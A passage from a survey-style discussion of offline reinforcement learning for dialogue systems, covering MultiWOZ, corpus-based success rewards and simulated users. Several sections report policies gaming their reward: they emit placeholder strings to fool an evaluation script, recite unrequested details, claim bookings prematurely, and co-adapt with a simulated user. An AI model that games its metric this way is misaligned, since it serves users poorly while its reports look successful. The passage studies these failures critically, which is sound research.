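In the earlier example, clerks ask about food first in 10% of conversations and offer a restaurant at once in the other 90%. Asking is worth 14 points and succeeds 90% of the time, while offering is worth 10 and succeeds 60% of the time. The table shows what the policy learns for different values of c.

| c | How often the policy asks first | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
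| 2 | 45% | 74% |
| 4 | 23% | 67% |
| Very large (pure imitation) | 10% | 63% |

If there is also an act that clerks take once in 10,000 turns and that the network overvalues at 16, the policy chooses it less than 1% of the time with c = 1 and 96% of the time with c = 0.2. A strong penalty prevents such mistakes but also limits use of the better strategy, because the formula doesn't distinguish rare acts that are good from rare acts that are overvalued.

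The other remedy is to make the value estimates pessimistic. Jaques and colleagues run the network several times with different parts switched off at random, and use the lowest estimate. For a familiar action the estimates might be 13.7, 14.0 and 14.3, so its value is 13.7. For an unfamiliar one they might be 16, 9 and 3, so its value drops to 3. The policy then avoids actions with little data in the corpus, including any that would have worked well.

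### Flight bookings from eight systems

Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008), in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, encountered the problem of untried actions well before the neural-network methods. They used 1,683 telephone calls from the COMMUNICATOR project, in which callers talked to eight systems about flights. The policy had to choose among 74 actions, and 61% of system turns occurred in a state that appeared only once in the data. To generalise between states, Henderson and colleagues described each state by 1,282 features, such as "the caller has given a departure city", and estimated returns from weighted sums of these features.

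A policy that chose the action with the highest estimated return behaved incoherently. It almost never did what the recorded systems had done in the same situation. It repeated questions the caller had already answered, and it chose closing actions at the start of the call. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the recorded systems took closing actions mainly in calls that were going well, so these actions looked valuable at every point in a call.

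Their solution combines the estimated return Q(s, a) with S(s, a), the estimated probability that one of the recorded systems would take the action. If an action leads somewhere the corpus doesn't cover, they assume a fixed low return u. The policy then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q_{\text{hybrid}}(s,a) = S(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a) - u\big)$$

If u is very low, the policy imitates the recorded systems. As u rises, the estimated returns have more influence. In the Cambridge example, asking about food scores 0.1 × (14 − u) and offering a restaurant scores 0.9 × (10 − u). Asking scores higher only if u is above 9.5, so the return assumed for unfamiliar situations must be nearly as high as the return of 10 estimated for offering. Henderson and colleagues got better results by setting u separately for each state, slightly below the estimated return for ending the call there.

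The policies were tested on simulated callers built from other parts of the corpus. A call earned 25 points for each of four travel details the system obtained and another 25 for each detail it confirmed, and it lost 1 point per system action.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated return | 34.9 |
| Recorded systems, up to the first flight offer | 127.1 |
| Imitation | 138.3 |
| Hybrid | 140.3 |

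Reinforcement learning improved on imitation by only two points, mostly by shortening calls, though the gain was statistically significant. More surprisingly, imitation beat the average of the systems it copied. Henderson and colleagues explain this as a kind of majority vote. The eight systems made different mistakes, so an action that most of them would take is less likely to be a mistake. One recorded system scored higher than the hybrid policy, at 148.9, but it also had a better speech recogniser than most of the others.

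Simulated callers from the same corpus are an easy test. A related experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers moved the hybrid policy to a town-information system and tested it with real users. Users believed they had completed 81.8% of their tasks with the hybrid policy, compared with 67.6% with a hand-written policy (p < 0.03).

### Chatbots and bargaining

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) applied both remedies to open-ended chat. They collected about 45,000 exchanges between people and more than 40 different chatbots, and rewarded signs of a good conversation, including positive emotion and laughter from the user. Eighty new people then talked to the trained bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The last column is the sum of the five ratings.

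| Bot | Quality | Diversity | Total (out of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 2.65 | 4.05 | 16.0 |
| Q-learning alone | 1.30 | 1.15 | 8.7 |
| Q-learning with pessimistic estimates | 1.53 | 1.60 | 9.4 |
| Q-learning with a penalty for leaving the language model | 2.23 | 2.65 | 12.2 |

Q-learning alone produced sentences such as "where did you say to me?". The penalty helped far more than pessimism, yet people still preferred the original model, which had received no reinforcement learning. The penalised bots did get more laughter and positive emotion from users, so they were better at what the reward measured, but they also repeated themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the bots to concentrate on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. They also conclude that their rewards captured too little of what makes a conversation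 good, which neither the penalty nor pessimism can correct.

Offline learning did better on a task with a clearer reward. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a seller to bargain over second-hand goods, using conversations in which pairs of crowd workers had played buyer and seller. The reward was the sale price as a fraction of the asking price, multiplied by 10, with a penalty of 20 if the deal fell through. At each turn, GPT-2, fine-tuned on these conversations, proposed five replies. The system combined them with five possible prices, and a separate network estimated the return for each of the 25 combinations. Because the candidates came from a model of human sellers, the network seldom had to score anything very unlike its training data.

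Verma and colleagues tested the sellers against five kinds of automated buyer. Revenue is the average sale price as a fraction of the asking price, counting failed deals as zero.

| Seller | Deals accepted | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Best candidate by estimated return | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| The same, with pessimistic estimates | 88.7% | 0.67 |

GPT-2 wrote fluently but handled prices poorly. In one conversation, a buyer offered $3,000 for a flat listed at $3,395, and GPT-2, as the seller, replied by asking for $2,200. Choosing among its candidate replies avoided many such mistakes without any practice against a buyer. Pessimism added little, probably because the choice of candidates already excluded most untried actions. However, the seller can only use tactics that appear in the language model's candidates. GPT-2 is small by current standards, and a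 stronger model would generate better replies, but the seller would still be limited to them.

### How far a small change can spread

One common way to train language models on stored conversations is to take a conversation up to some turn, have the model write the next reply, and reward that reply. The model never continues from its own earlier replies. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how much difference this can make.

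Let π′ be the policy that produced the recordings and π the new one. A dialogue has H turns, numbered from 0 to H − 1, and the reward for each turn lies between −R_max and R_max. The deviation ε_i measures how differently the two policies behave at turn i. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each possible reply, averaged over the recorded histories. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 2 if they never choose the same reply. If π differs from π′ only by moving 1% of the probability from one reply to another, the deviation is 0.02.

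Let Δ_t be the same kind of distance between the histories that the two policies have produced by turn t. Both start from the same point, so Δ_0 = 0. Each turn adds at most its own deviation:

$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_t \le \varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

The user adds nothing to the distance, because the same history and reply lead to the same distribution of responses whichever policy produced them. The expected reward at turn t depends on the history and the reply, so it differs between the policies by at most

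$$R_{\max}(\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t) \le R_{\max}(\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t)$$

The first deviation appears in this limit at all H turns, the second at H − 1 of them, and so on. If J is the expected return, adding up the turns gives

$$\big|J(\pi') - J(\pi)\big| \;\le\; R_{\max}\,\big[\,H\varepsilon_0 + (H-1)\,\varepsilon_1 + \dots + 2\,\varepsilon_{H-2} + \varepsilon_{H-1}\,\big]$$

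A deviation at turn i can therefore cost up to H − i times its size, because it can affect that turn and every later one. With ten turns and a deviation of 0.02 at each, the limit is

$$0.02 \times (10 + 9 + \dots + 1) = 0.02 \times 55 = 1.1$$

times the maximum reward for one turn. With twenty turns it is 0.02 × 210 = 4.2, nearly four times as much for a dialogue twice as long. In general, the limit grows with the square of the length.

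The formula gives the worst case, in which a conversation that leaves the recorded path drops from the best possible reward to the worst and never recovers. In practice, a slightly different question often leads back to the same booking. The formula limits gains as much as losses, since it bounds only the size of the difference between the two returns. A policy that never deviates has a limit of zero because it behaves exactly like the recorded one, including its mistakes.

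The quadratic growth also depends on rewards being spread over the whole dialogue. If only the last turn earns a reward, the same argument gives 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 times that reward, a figure that grows in proportion to the dialogue's length. Many current systems are rewarded this way, including those in Wang and colleagues' own experiments.

### Four limits that need different remedies

Poor coverage means the corpus has too few examples of an action, or none. Adding conversations helps only if someone in them takes that action.

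Recording more skilled speakers can make a corpus's coverage worse. An excellent clerk who handles every request the same way provides a good example to imitate but no evidence about alternatives. NJFun's random choices were a poor example to imitate, but they let Singh and colleagues compare the options. Someone collecting a corpus therefore has to decide whether it is mainly for imitating the speakers or for learning a better policy than theirs.

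Faulty labels can mislead a policy even when the conversations are good. In the COMMUNICATOR data, the annotation used one code for both greeting the caller and saying goodbye. Because this action was strongly associated with the start of a call, the hybrid policy never chose it at the end, and so never ended a call. Henderson and colleagues had to add a rule that closed the call after the first flight offer. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the labels were less accurate about which details the system had obtained and confirmed, adding reinforcement learning to imitation made the policy slightly worse.

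Finally, a corpus may lack examples of recovery from the new policy's own mistakes. The clerks in MultiWOZ read typed messages, so a telephone system can't learn from their conversations how to recover after mishearing "centre" as "south". Recordings of earlier automated systems do contain misunderstandings, but these may differ from the new policy's.

Levine and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Ross and colleagues that shows the limits of a fixed corpus even when its labels are perfect. If a policy is trained on the right action for every recorded state and still errs in a fraction ε of them, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over H turns grows with H²ε. This is because one mistake can lead to a state the policy has never seen, where it makes more. If an expert also labels the states that the policy itself reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. With ten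 turns and an error rate of 1%, these terms are 1 and 0.1. The improvement requires new interaction, so relabelling the old corpus cannot provide it.

### When a corpus is enough

A corpus works best when the dialogues are short, the policy has only a few decisions to learn, the recorded speakers made those decisions in varied ways, and the result was measured reliably. For example, NJFun chose its opening question at random, so with about 155 calls for each version, a designer could compare completion rates directly. A corpus may also be enough when the aim is only to match competent staff on routine requests, because a policy that stays close to their behaviour seldom reaches unfamiliar states.

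A policy trained offline can also do better than the average conversation in its corpus. The policy that imitated the eight flight systems did so by averaging out their separate mistakes, and the bargaining system beat plain imitation by choosing the best of several human-like replies. Stored conversations still help language models. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on recorded histories raised accuracy on a maths-tutoring task from 82.3% to 85.0%, though practice with a simulated user raised it further.

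The Bellman update also lets a policy combine parts of different dialogues. Suppose some clerks ask about food first and get a suitable table 90% of the time, but never give the reference number. Other clerks offer a restaurant at once, get a suitable table 60% of the time, and always give the number. If success requires both, the first group never succeeds and the second succeeds 60% of the time. But both groups reach the state in which the tourist has a table and no number. The learner finds from the second group that giving the number in that state leads to success. The update carries that value back to the first group's opening question, and the resulting policy asks about food, books the table and gives the number. It succeeds 90% of the time, although no recorded clerk did all three.

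This works only if the two groups' situations are the same. If tourists who have answered several questions are more likely to hang up before hearing the number, and the state doesn't record how many questions they have answered, the learner's estimate of 90% will be too high.

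## Why can success measured on a corpus mislead training?

Researchers working with MultiWOZ scored new policies on its recordings by keeping the tourist's lines and replacing the clerk's replies with the policy's, although a recording can't show how the tourist would have answered the new replies. The resulting corpus-based success rate became the standard way to compare systems on MultiWOZ, and some researchers also used it as the reward in training.

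### Scoring replies that no user read

Zhao and colleagues introduced this reward in 2019, in their work on latent actions, because nobody had yet built a user simulator for MultiWOZ. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a recorded dialogue at random.
2. At each of the clerk's turns, give the policy the recorded conversation so far and have it write its own reply.
3. Replace the clerk's replies with the policy's, and check whether the result offers a suitable venue and includes every detail requested in the tourist's written goal. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
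4. Update the policy so that the replies in rewarded dialogues become more likely.

Suppose the recording runs u₁, c₁, u₂, c₂ and so on, where u is a line from the tourist and c a reply from the clerk. The policy writes its reply a_t after reading the real conversation up to u_t. The check in step 3 then runs on

$$u_1,\ a_1,\ u_2,\ a_2,\ \dots,\ u_T,\ a_T$$

This sequence is a pseudo-dialogue. The tourist wrote u₂ in answer to c₁, but here it follows a₁. If a₁ differs in substance from c₁, the conversation stops making sense, a fault known as context mismatch.

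Training this way does little to encourage a policy to ask questions. If the clerk asked about food, the tourist's answer appears in the next recorded line whether or not the policy asked. The policy's question goes unanswered if the clerk didn't ask it too. In the earlier Cambridge example, asking about food first was the better choice, but under this procedure the question earns no reward. Zhao and colleagues compare their set-up to a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which each choice affects the reward but not the next situation.

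The check also counts a placeholder as the actual detail. These systems write a marker for the restaurant's phone number, for example, and other software fills in the value later, so the check can't detect a wrong number.

### A policy that recites everything

In the following constructed example, the tourist wants a moderately priced British restaurant in the centre, along with its phone number and postcode. Round brackets mark placeholders.

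| Turn | Tourist's recorded line | Clerk's recorded reply | New policy's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'd like a British restaurant in the centre." | "What price range do you have in mind?" | "(Name) is at (address), (postcode). The phone number is (phone)." |
| 2 | "Moderate. Which one would you choose for a birthday?" | "I'd go to (name)." | "(Name) is at (address), (postcode). The phone number is (phone)." |
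| 3 | "Great. Can I have the phone number and postcode?" | "It's (phone), and the postcode is (postcode)." | "(Name) is at (address), (postcode). The phone number is (phone)." |

The policy earns the full reward because its replies contain a restaurant, a phone number and a postcode. It names a restaurant before it has the price range, and it does not answer the question about the birthday. A live tourist could complain or leave, but the recorded one says "Great" and asks for details the policy has already given twice.

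Reciting everything can even score higher than answering properly. Suppose a policy that only answers what the tourist asks remembers each of the two details in turn 3 with a probability of 90%. It passes 0.9² = 81% of the time. A policy that is just as forgetful but tries to include both details in every reply has three chances at each, so it passes

$$(1 - 0.1^3)^2 \approx 99.8\%$$

of the time, if its lapses are independent. A turn cost wouldn't discourage this, because the recording fixes the length at three turns for both policies.

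Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they trained a model that chose every word separately. Its success rate rose from 61.0% to 79.1%, while its BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 1.4. When asked about a train, it produced a string of placeholders for train numbers, places and days with hardly any words between them. They write that the model learned to output these items "to fool the evaluation script". Their latent-action model wrote readable English and had almost the same success rate, 79.2%, so the success check did not distinguish the two.

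Readable replies can have the same fault. Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, print a pseudo-dialogue by LAVA, their group's earlier latent-action system, that counts as a success. The user asks for a place to stay, and LAVA responds with a hotel's address, postcode and phone number. When the user asks about its star rating, LAVA gives the area, phone number and postcode. Later, the user asks for a hotel and a booking. In the corpus, the clerk suggested a hotel and asked how it sounded, but LAVA replies that it has booked the room. In the next recorded line, the user approves of the clerk's suggestion and asks for a reservation, which LAVA has supposedly already made.

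Ramachandran and colleagues describe two habits in policies trained on small parts of MultiWOZ, with rewards learned from automatic scores. "Cautious" agents packed their replies with unrequested information, which protects against losing reward for a missing detail. "Greedy" agents made bookings too early, for example ordering a taxi before they knew the destination or the departure time. When ten people rated replies from several systems, LAVA's did poorly despite its high automatic scores. Ramachandran and colleagues suspect that LAVA exploits gaps in its reward, and consider its low BLEU score a warning sign. Low BLEU is weak evidence by itself, but the human ratings also support this suspicion.

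### Did LAVA outperform the human clerks?

In the original LAVA paper, Lubis and colleagues trained the system with the reward from Zhao and colleagues and reported 94.8% corpus success, compared with 82.3% for the people who had played the clerks. They caution that the user's turns stay the same whatever the system says, and they call for tests with people despite the apparently superhuman score.

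Much of the lead seems to come from a change in the scoring script. The original script required the system to give a train's identification number even if the user hadn't asked for it. A later version dropped that requirement when the system had found a suitable train. The same LAVA replies scored 83.4% with the original script and 94.8% with the later one. The clerks' 82.3% probably comes from the original script, because Zhao and colleagues had already published the same figure in 2019. If so, LAVA was only about one point ahead when scored with the same script.

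Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, found that such inconsistencies were common. Research groups prepared the data and calculated the scores in different ways, so their published results weren't directly comparable. When Nekvinda and Dušek rescored 13 systems under conditions as equal as they could make them, LAVA reached 93.5% and the clerks 90.9%.

The choice of script matters even more when the score is a reward. A policy trained with the original script would lose points for not giving train numbers to users who didn't need them. A consistent script makes comparisons fairer, but it still scores pseudo-dialogues, so it can't remove context mismatch.

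### The same systems with people

Lubis and colleagues tested LAVA and three other systems with paid participants in 2022, collecting 400 dialogues per system. Each participant received a goal, typed messages to a system and then reported whether the system had met the goal.

AuGPT is a version of the language model GPT-2, trained on MultiWOZ and two other dialogue collections. HDSA predicts a set of dialogue acts and then puts them into words. LAVA+PLAS is a variant of LAVA that learned from a critic, a network that estimates returns, instead of from corpus success. None of these systems interacted with users during training.

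| System | Corpus success | Critic's score | Success with simulated users | Success with people | People's rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 67.2% | 52.45 | 83.3% | 90.75% | 4.34 |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4% | 51.76 | 45.3% | 63.0% | 3.34 |
| LAVA | 94.8% | 48.95 | 40.0% | 63.25% | 3.44 |
| HDSA | 74.5% | 49.00 | 25.9% | 55.25% | 3.09 |
| Human clerks | 82.3% | 52.68 | – | – | – |

AuGPT had the lowest corpus success of the four systems but the highest success with people. LAVA had by far the highest corpus success, yet more than a third of its conversations with people failed.

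Context mismatch is only one possible reason for this reversal. AuGPT had seen orders of magnitude more text than the other systems, and Lubis and colleagues credit this for its better understanding and more natural replies. LAVA also had an easier task on the corpus, where the annotations gave it the correct record of what the user wanted. With people, it depended on a state tracker that got the whole record right only 52% of the time. If its reply contained a placeholder that the software couldn't fill, the user was asked to repeat the request. HDSA had the same problems and also did much worse with people than on the corpus, although it hadn't been trained on corpus success.

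Comparing LAVA with LAVA+PLAS avoids most of these complications. The two have similar designs and used the same tracker and the same method of filling placeholders. On the corpus, LAVA was 21.4 points ahead. With people, the difference was a quarter of a point, with a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points. LAVA's advantage from training on corpus success therefore didn't carry over to conversations with people.

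### What the correlations can and can't establish

Lubis and colleagues also calculated how closely each automatic measure tracked success with people. They conclude that corpus success has a moderate inverse correlation with human judgement (−0.46) and that the critic has a strong positive one (0.755).

Their table labels these numbers as Fleiss' kappa, which measures how often several raters assign the same category. That label can't be right, because the measures are percentages and averages, not categories. Pearson correlations computed from the published scores match both numbers exactly, so the arithmetic is sound.

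The more serious problem is that each correlation rests on four systems. With four points and no real relationship, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, assuming normally distributed scores. The chance of a result at least as far from zero as r is then

$$p = 1 - |r|$$

This gives p-values of 0.54 for corpus success and about 0.25 for the critic, both well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at that threshold, and the correlation for success with simulated users does, at 0.991.

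The results also depend heavily on AuGPT. Without it, the correlation for corpus success changes from −0.46 to +0.48, and the critic's falls from 0.755 to 0.46. The two measures perform about equally well on the remaining three systems, though three systems provide even less evidence than four. The study therefore doesn't establish that high corpus success predicts poor results with people, or that the critic is a better guide. It gives stronger evidence that a large gain in corpus success can bring no gain with people, as the comparison between LAVA and LAVA+PLAS suggests.

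### How the critic avoids context mismatch

The critic estimates the return that a policy could expect, without ever placing a recorded line after a reply that its speaker hadn't read. Its input s_t is the recorded conversation up to the user's line u_t, along with the user's goal. In training, it learns the value of the clerk's actual reply:

$$Q(s_t, c_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \gamma\, Q\big(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

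The next situation, s_{t+1}, ends with u_{t+1}, which the user actually wrote in reply to c_t. The policy π appears only at the end of the formula, where the critic estimates the value of its next reply. The reward r_t is 0 until the last turn, where it is 1 if the recorded dialogue is marked as successful in MultiWOZ and 0 otherwise. To score a system, Lubis and colleagues train a critic for it on the recordings, then average the critic's estimates for the system's first reply in each test dialogue.

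In the hotel example, the critic scores LAVA's answer about the star rating as if it followed the clerk's earlier reply, not LAVA's own. Its estimate fell from 0.473 for LAVA's first reply to 0.416 for the last, while the corpus check gave the dialogue the maximum score. The critic may give lower estimates to replies that don't fit the conversation, but Lubis and colleagues print no coherent dialogue for comparison.

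No user ever responded to the policy's replies, so the critic has to estimate their value from similar replies by the clerks. This is a weakness because offline learners tend to overestimate untried actions. Lubis and colleagues counter this with the same kind of pessimistic estimates that Jaques and colleagues used. The resulting scores don't correspond to success rates, since the clerks' dialogues score only 52.68 even though 82.3% of them succeeded. The scores are also close together, so small errors in the critic could change the ranking. For example, the critic rates LAVA and HDSA equally, although people reported success 8 percentage points more often with LAVA.

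Training on the critic's estimates raised the policy's corpus success from 52.0% after imitation alone to 67.5%, and its success with simulated users from 31.9% to 39.4%. Both automatic measures are averages over five training runs. Corpus success still had some influence, because Lubis and colleagues used it to choose which version of the policy to keep.

When people tested the systems, however, LAVA+PLAS did no better than LAVA. Its success rate was 63.0% against 63.25%, and its average rating was slightly lower. The critic had scored it 2.8 points above LAVA, most of the 3.5-point range among the four systems. LAVA+PLAS may have gained partly by exploiting errors in this kind of critic, as a policy can with any proxy reward. Or the tracker and the simple language model may have limited both systems so much that a better policy couldn't improve the results. A test with a better tracker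 could help distinguish these explanations.

### When the corpus score is too low

Context mismatch can also penalise a good policy. Suppose a user needs a taxi and the system asks where the journey starts, but the clerk in the recording asked about the time. The user's next line is still "I want to arrive by 12:45," so the system's sensible question goes unanswered. Some systems also take their own earlier replies as input instead of the clerk's, and the incoherent history can cause errors in later turns.

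*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect by testing three systems on recorded dialogues and with a simulated user that responded to what the systems said. The simulated user was a language model that tracked which parts of its goal were unmet. A separate network, trained to distinguish real sequences of lines from random ones, rated how well each line followed from the previous one.

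| System | Success on recordings | Success with simulated user | Coherence on recordings | Coherence with simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% | 82.7 | 97.0 |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% | 82.8 | 95.9 |
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% | 83.7 | 97.1 |

All three systems did better in interaction, by 5.6 to 9.2 points, and UBAR overtook MTTOD. The simulated user may also have been easier to serve than the people in MultiWOZ, so the difference can't be attributed to context mismatch alone. But the low coherence on recordings suggests that mismatch was common, since the original human conversations scored 93.1 for coherence.

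These systems had learned mainly by imitating clerks, whereas LAVA had trained directly on corpus success, so the measure that understated their performance could overstate LAVA's. Mismatch can hide a success when a policy behaves sensibly but differently from the clerk, but it also hides the objections a user would likely raise to a policy that has learned to recite details.

Cheng and colleagues then trained MTTOD and the simulated user together. Both received a reward of 1 when their conversation met the user's goal and 0 otherwise. Over five training runs, the average inform rate (the share of dialogues with a suitable venue) reached 98.0% and the success rate 97.1%.

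Cheng and colleagues suggest that MultiWOZ may already be close to solved, and that the mismatch in the old tests had lowered the scores of systems capable of nearly perfect performance. MTTOD's rise from 85.4% to 91.0% supports this, because the test changed but the system didn't. They conclude that the field needs harder datasets.

The other reading is that the system and the simulated user adapted to each other. Either can raise the shared reward, so the simulated user may have learned to make requests in a form that MTTOD handled well. Cheng and colleagues tested the trained system with the trained simulated user, and no people took part. The system's language also got worse, with coherence dropping from 97.1 to 93.8 and a fluency measure, where lower is better, rising from 0.79 to 0.87. When the user asked for the postcode and phone number of a restaurant called Cote, the trained system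 replied that "Cote is cb21uf", which is the postcode. Cheng and colleagues attribute such replies to the reward, which depends on key details such as postcodes and not on how a sentence reads.

Both explanations may be partly true, but the 97.1% success rate is weak evidence that MultiWOZ is solved. Testing the trained system with the original simulated user would show how much of the last six points depends on its dialogue partner, and testing it with people would show whether the gain is useful. Adding fluency or coherence to the reward didn't reliably fix the language. With fluency in the reward, success ranged from 79.6% to 96.9% across five runs, compared with 95.7% to 98.5% without it.

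### What papers from 2025 and 2026 measure

Some recent research still uses MultiWOZ but scores complete conversations instead of pseudo-dialogues. One example is LUSTER, the system that combines rewards for emotion and success, by Feng and colleagues in the group that built LAVA. They use recorded conversations only for the first stage, imitation. Reinforcement learning and testing then use a simulated user that answers the system's actual replies.

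LUSTER also writes real names and numbers instead of placeholders. The simulated user has to extract these details from the wording, and only what it extracts counts towards success. A string of disconnected items is therefore less likely to pass than under the old check. Feng and colleagues say this makes the test harder, which partly explains why earlier systems did poorly on it. The system could still give unrequested details without failing, as in the usual MultiWOZ test.

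Zhao and colleagues (2026), who infer constraints with a language model, likewise train with a simulated user and report the success rate. Unlike recorded users, the people in their tests could end a conversation that had become incoherent or unproductive, and it then counted as a failure. Acikgoz and colleagues also tested *SpeakRL* in full conversations with a simulated user.

None of these three papers uses corpus success as its training reward or main result, but three papers are too few to show how common the measure still is. Part of the older procedure certainly survives, because language models are still trained on recorded histories, a method Wang, Yuan and colleagues studied in 2026. This method scores each reply directly, so it never has to pair the model's reply with a user's line that was written in answer to something else. But the model still doesn't learn how the user would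 have responded to its reply.

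## Does practice with simulated users remove the limits of a corpus?

A simulated tourist, unlike a recorded one, can answer questions that the clerk never asked. If the policy asks about parking, the simulator replies, the conversation continues from there, and the reward depends on how it ends. The policy can try actions that no clerk took and practise recovering from its own mistakes. Context mismatch also disappears, because each user turn responds to what the system just said.

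A policy trained with a simulated user learns what works on the simulator, which may not work on people. If no clerk in the corpus asked about parking, a simulator trained on that corpus has no examples of how a tourist would answer. Its reply is a guess, much like an offline learner's estimate of the value of an untried action. A rule-based simulator gives the answer its programmer expected, and one based on a language model answers as that model tends to.

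### How a simulator produces the next user turn

The agenda-based simulator dates from 2007, and eleven years later Kreyssig and colleagues still counted it among the most popular tools for training policies. It exchanges dialogue acts with the policy, not sentences, and works roughly like this:

1. Draw a goal at random, such as an Australasian restaurant in the centre and its phone number.
2. Turn the goal into a stack of acts that the user still has to perform. The stack might have inform(food=Australasian) and inform(area=centre) at the top, request(phone) below them and bye() at the bottom.
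3. After each system turn, update the stack by hand-written rules. If the system asks about the area, that act moves to the top. If the system has misheard the food, a correction goes on top. If no restaurant matches, the goal changes to British food and the new constraint goes on top.
4. Take one or more acts off the top as the user's reply.

A simulated user built from hand-written rules needs no recorded dialogues, although data can improve it. It keeps to its goal, but it can react only in ways the rules cover.

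Corpus-trained simulators learn their reactions from recordings. The simplest is the bigram model, which estimates the probability of each user act given the system's last act:

$$P(a_{\text{user}} \mid a_{\text{system}}) = \frac{\text{times } a_{\text{user}} \text{ followed } a_{\text{system}}}{\text{times } a_{\text{system}} \text{ occurred}}$$

If the system asked about food 100 times and callers named a food 70 times, the simulator names one with probability 0.7. It has no goal and no memory beyond the last act, so it may ask for British food in one turn and Italian in the next. Later designs partly fixed this. Levin's model allows only sensible pairs of acts, and Pietquin's adds a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

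Kreyssig and colleagues built a neural simulator that writes whole sentences. They trained it on DSTC2, a corpus of telephone conversations between people and a restaurant system. For each dialogue, the simulator draws a goal that includes a food type with probability 0.66, an area with probability 0.62 and a price range with probability 0.58. It redraws the 5% of goals that include none of these. After each system turn, it records what the system did, which requests are still unanswered, which details the system got wrong and which constraints the goal contains. One recurrent network reads these records from the start of the dialogue, and a second writes the user's reply word by word. The second network samples each word, so the same situation can produce different replies.

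People who change their minds make such a simulator harder to train. DSTC2 gives only one goal per dialogue, the final one. If a caller asks for Eritrean food and settles for Spanish, the final goal is Spanish, which makes the earlier request look like a mistake. Kreyssig and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the last turn. They gave each turn the constraints of the turn after it, unless the caller had by then named a different value for the same slot. The simulator could then learn to start with one goal and change it when the system found no match.

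A language-model simulator needs only a prompt. Wang and colleagues' prompt contains the task, the correct answer or finished document, and the conversation so far. It instructs the model to be vague at first, make little effort and occasionally get things wrong. The model writes a short summary of the assistant's current solution, a private thought and then the user's message. When the simulated user is satisfied or sees no point in continuing, the model sends a predefined signal to end the conversation.

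### Learning and testing with the same user

In 2005, researchers usually tested a policy on the same simulator they had used to train it. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues investigated what this practice could hide. They trained three user models (bigram, Levin and Pietquin) on 697 calls from COMMUNICATOR, the flight-booking project that Henderson and colleagues later used. The models learned from the speech recogniser's output instead of exact transcripts, so they imitated recognition errors as well as the callers' behaviour.

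Each model then trained a policy to fill and confirm four slots: origin, destination, date and time. Each slot could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. With 256 possible actions, there were 20,736 state-action combinations, far too many for 697 calls to cover. A simulator could supply as many dialogues as the learner needed, and each policy trained for 100,000 cycles.

Schatzmann and colleagues scored test dialogues by the same rule as Henderson and colleagues, with points for filled and confirmed slots and a small penalty for each system action. The policy trained on the bigram model scored 129.9 when tested on the same model, which seemed 20% better than the 108.2 that the best hand-written system had scored with real callers. The same policy scored only 62.9 when the Pietquin model simulated the caller.

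In the reverse test, policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin models did about as well on the bigram model as the policy that had trained on it. Testing on the bigram model alone would therefore not have revealed the weakness of one of the three policies.

These results don't show how the learned policies would have done with people. The scores of 108.2 and 129.9 aren't directly comparable, because the hand-written systems had real callers and the learned ones had simulated callers. Schatzmann and colleagues treat the Pietquin model as the better imitation because it is more sophisticated, but they also cite earlier work in which simple statistics were often enough to tell simulated dialogues from real ones.

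### Do simulated results carry over to people?

In 2011, Rieser and Lemon reported training a policy on simulated users, which they had built from a small Wizard-of-Oz collection before any working system existed. The policy earned about 50 times as much reward in simulation as one that imitated the average wizard, and 18 times as much with real users, who also rated it about 10% higher. The reward ratios mean little by themselves, since adding a constant to every dialogue's reward would change them without changing anyone's behaviour. But it is encouraging that the learned policy's advantage in simulation held up with real users.

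Kreyssig and colleagues trained one policy with their neural simulator and another with the agenda-based one. They tested each policy on the simulator it hadn't trained with, and then tested both with people. The policy trained with the neural simulator did better in both tests. The cross-simulator test ranked the policies the same way as the human test, but with only two policies, that could easily have been luck.

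The eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge, held in 2019, shows that success with a simulated user does not always carry over to people. Teams built systems for MultiWOZ tasks, and the organisers evaluated them with a simulated user and with people. The winner with the simulator completed 88.8% of its dialogues. A different system won the human evaluation, completing 68.3%. Someone who relied on the simulator would have chosen the wrong system and overestimated its success rate with people by at least 20 points.

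A simulator may be good enough to tell a strong system from a weak one but still be unreliable for ranking close competitors. In the comparison by Lubis and colleagues, simulated users correctly put AuGPT far ahead of three other systems. They also put LAVA+PLAS about five points ahead of LAVA, but people found no difference between those two.

### Language models make easy customers

Language models write far more natural messages than earlier simulators did, but they don't behave much like customers. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 of them with the 451 people in their τ-bench study. These are some of the differences between people and GPT-4o:

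| Share of user turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

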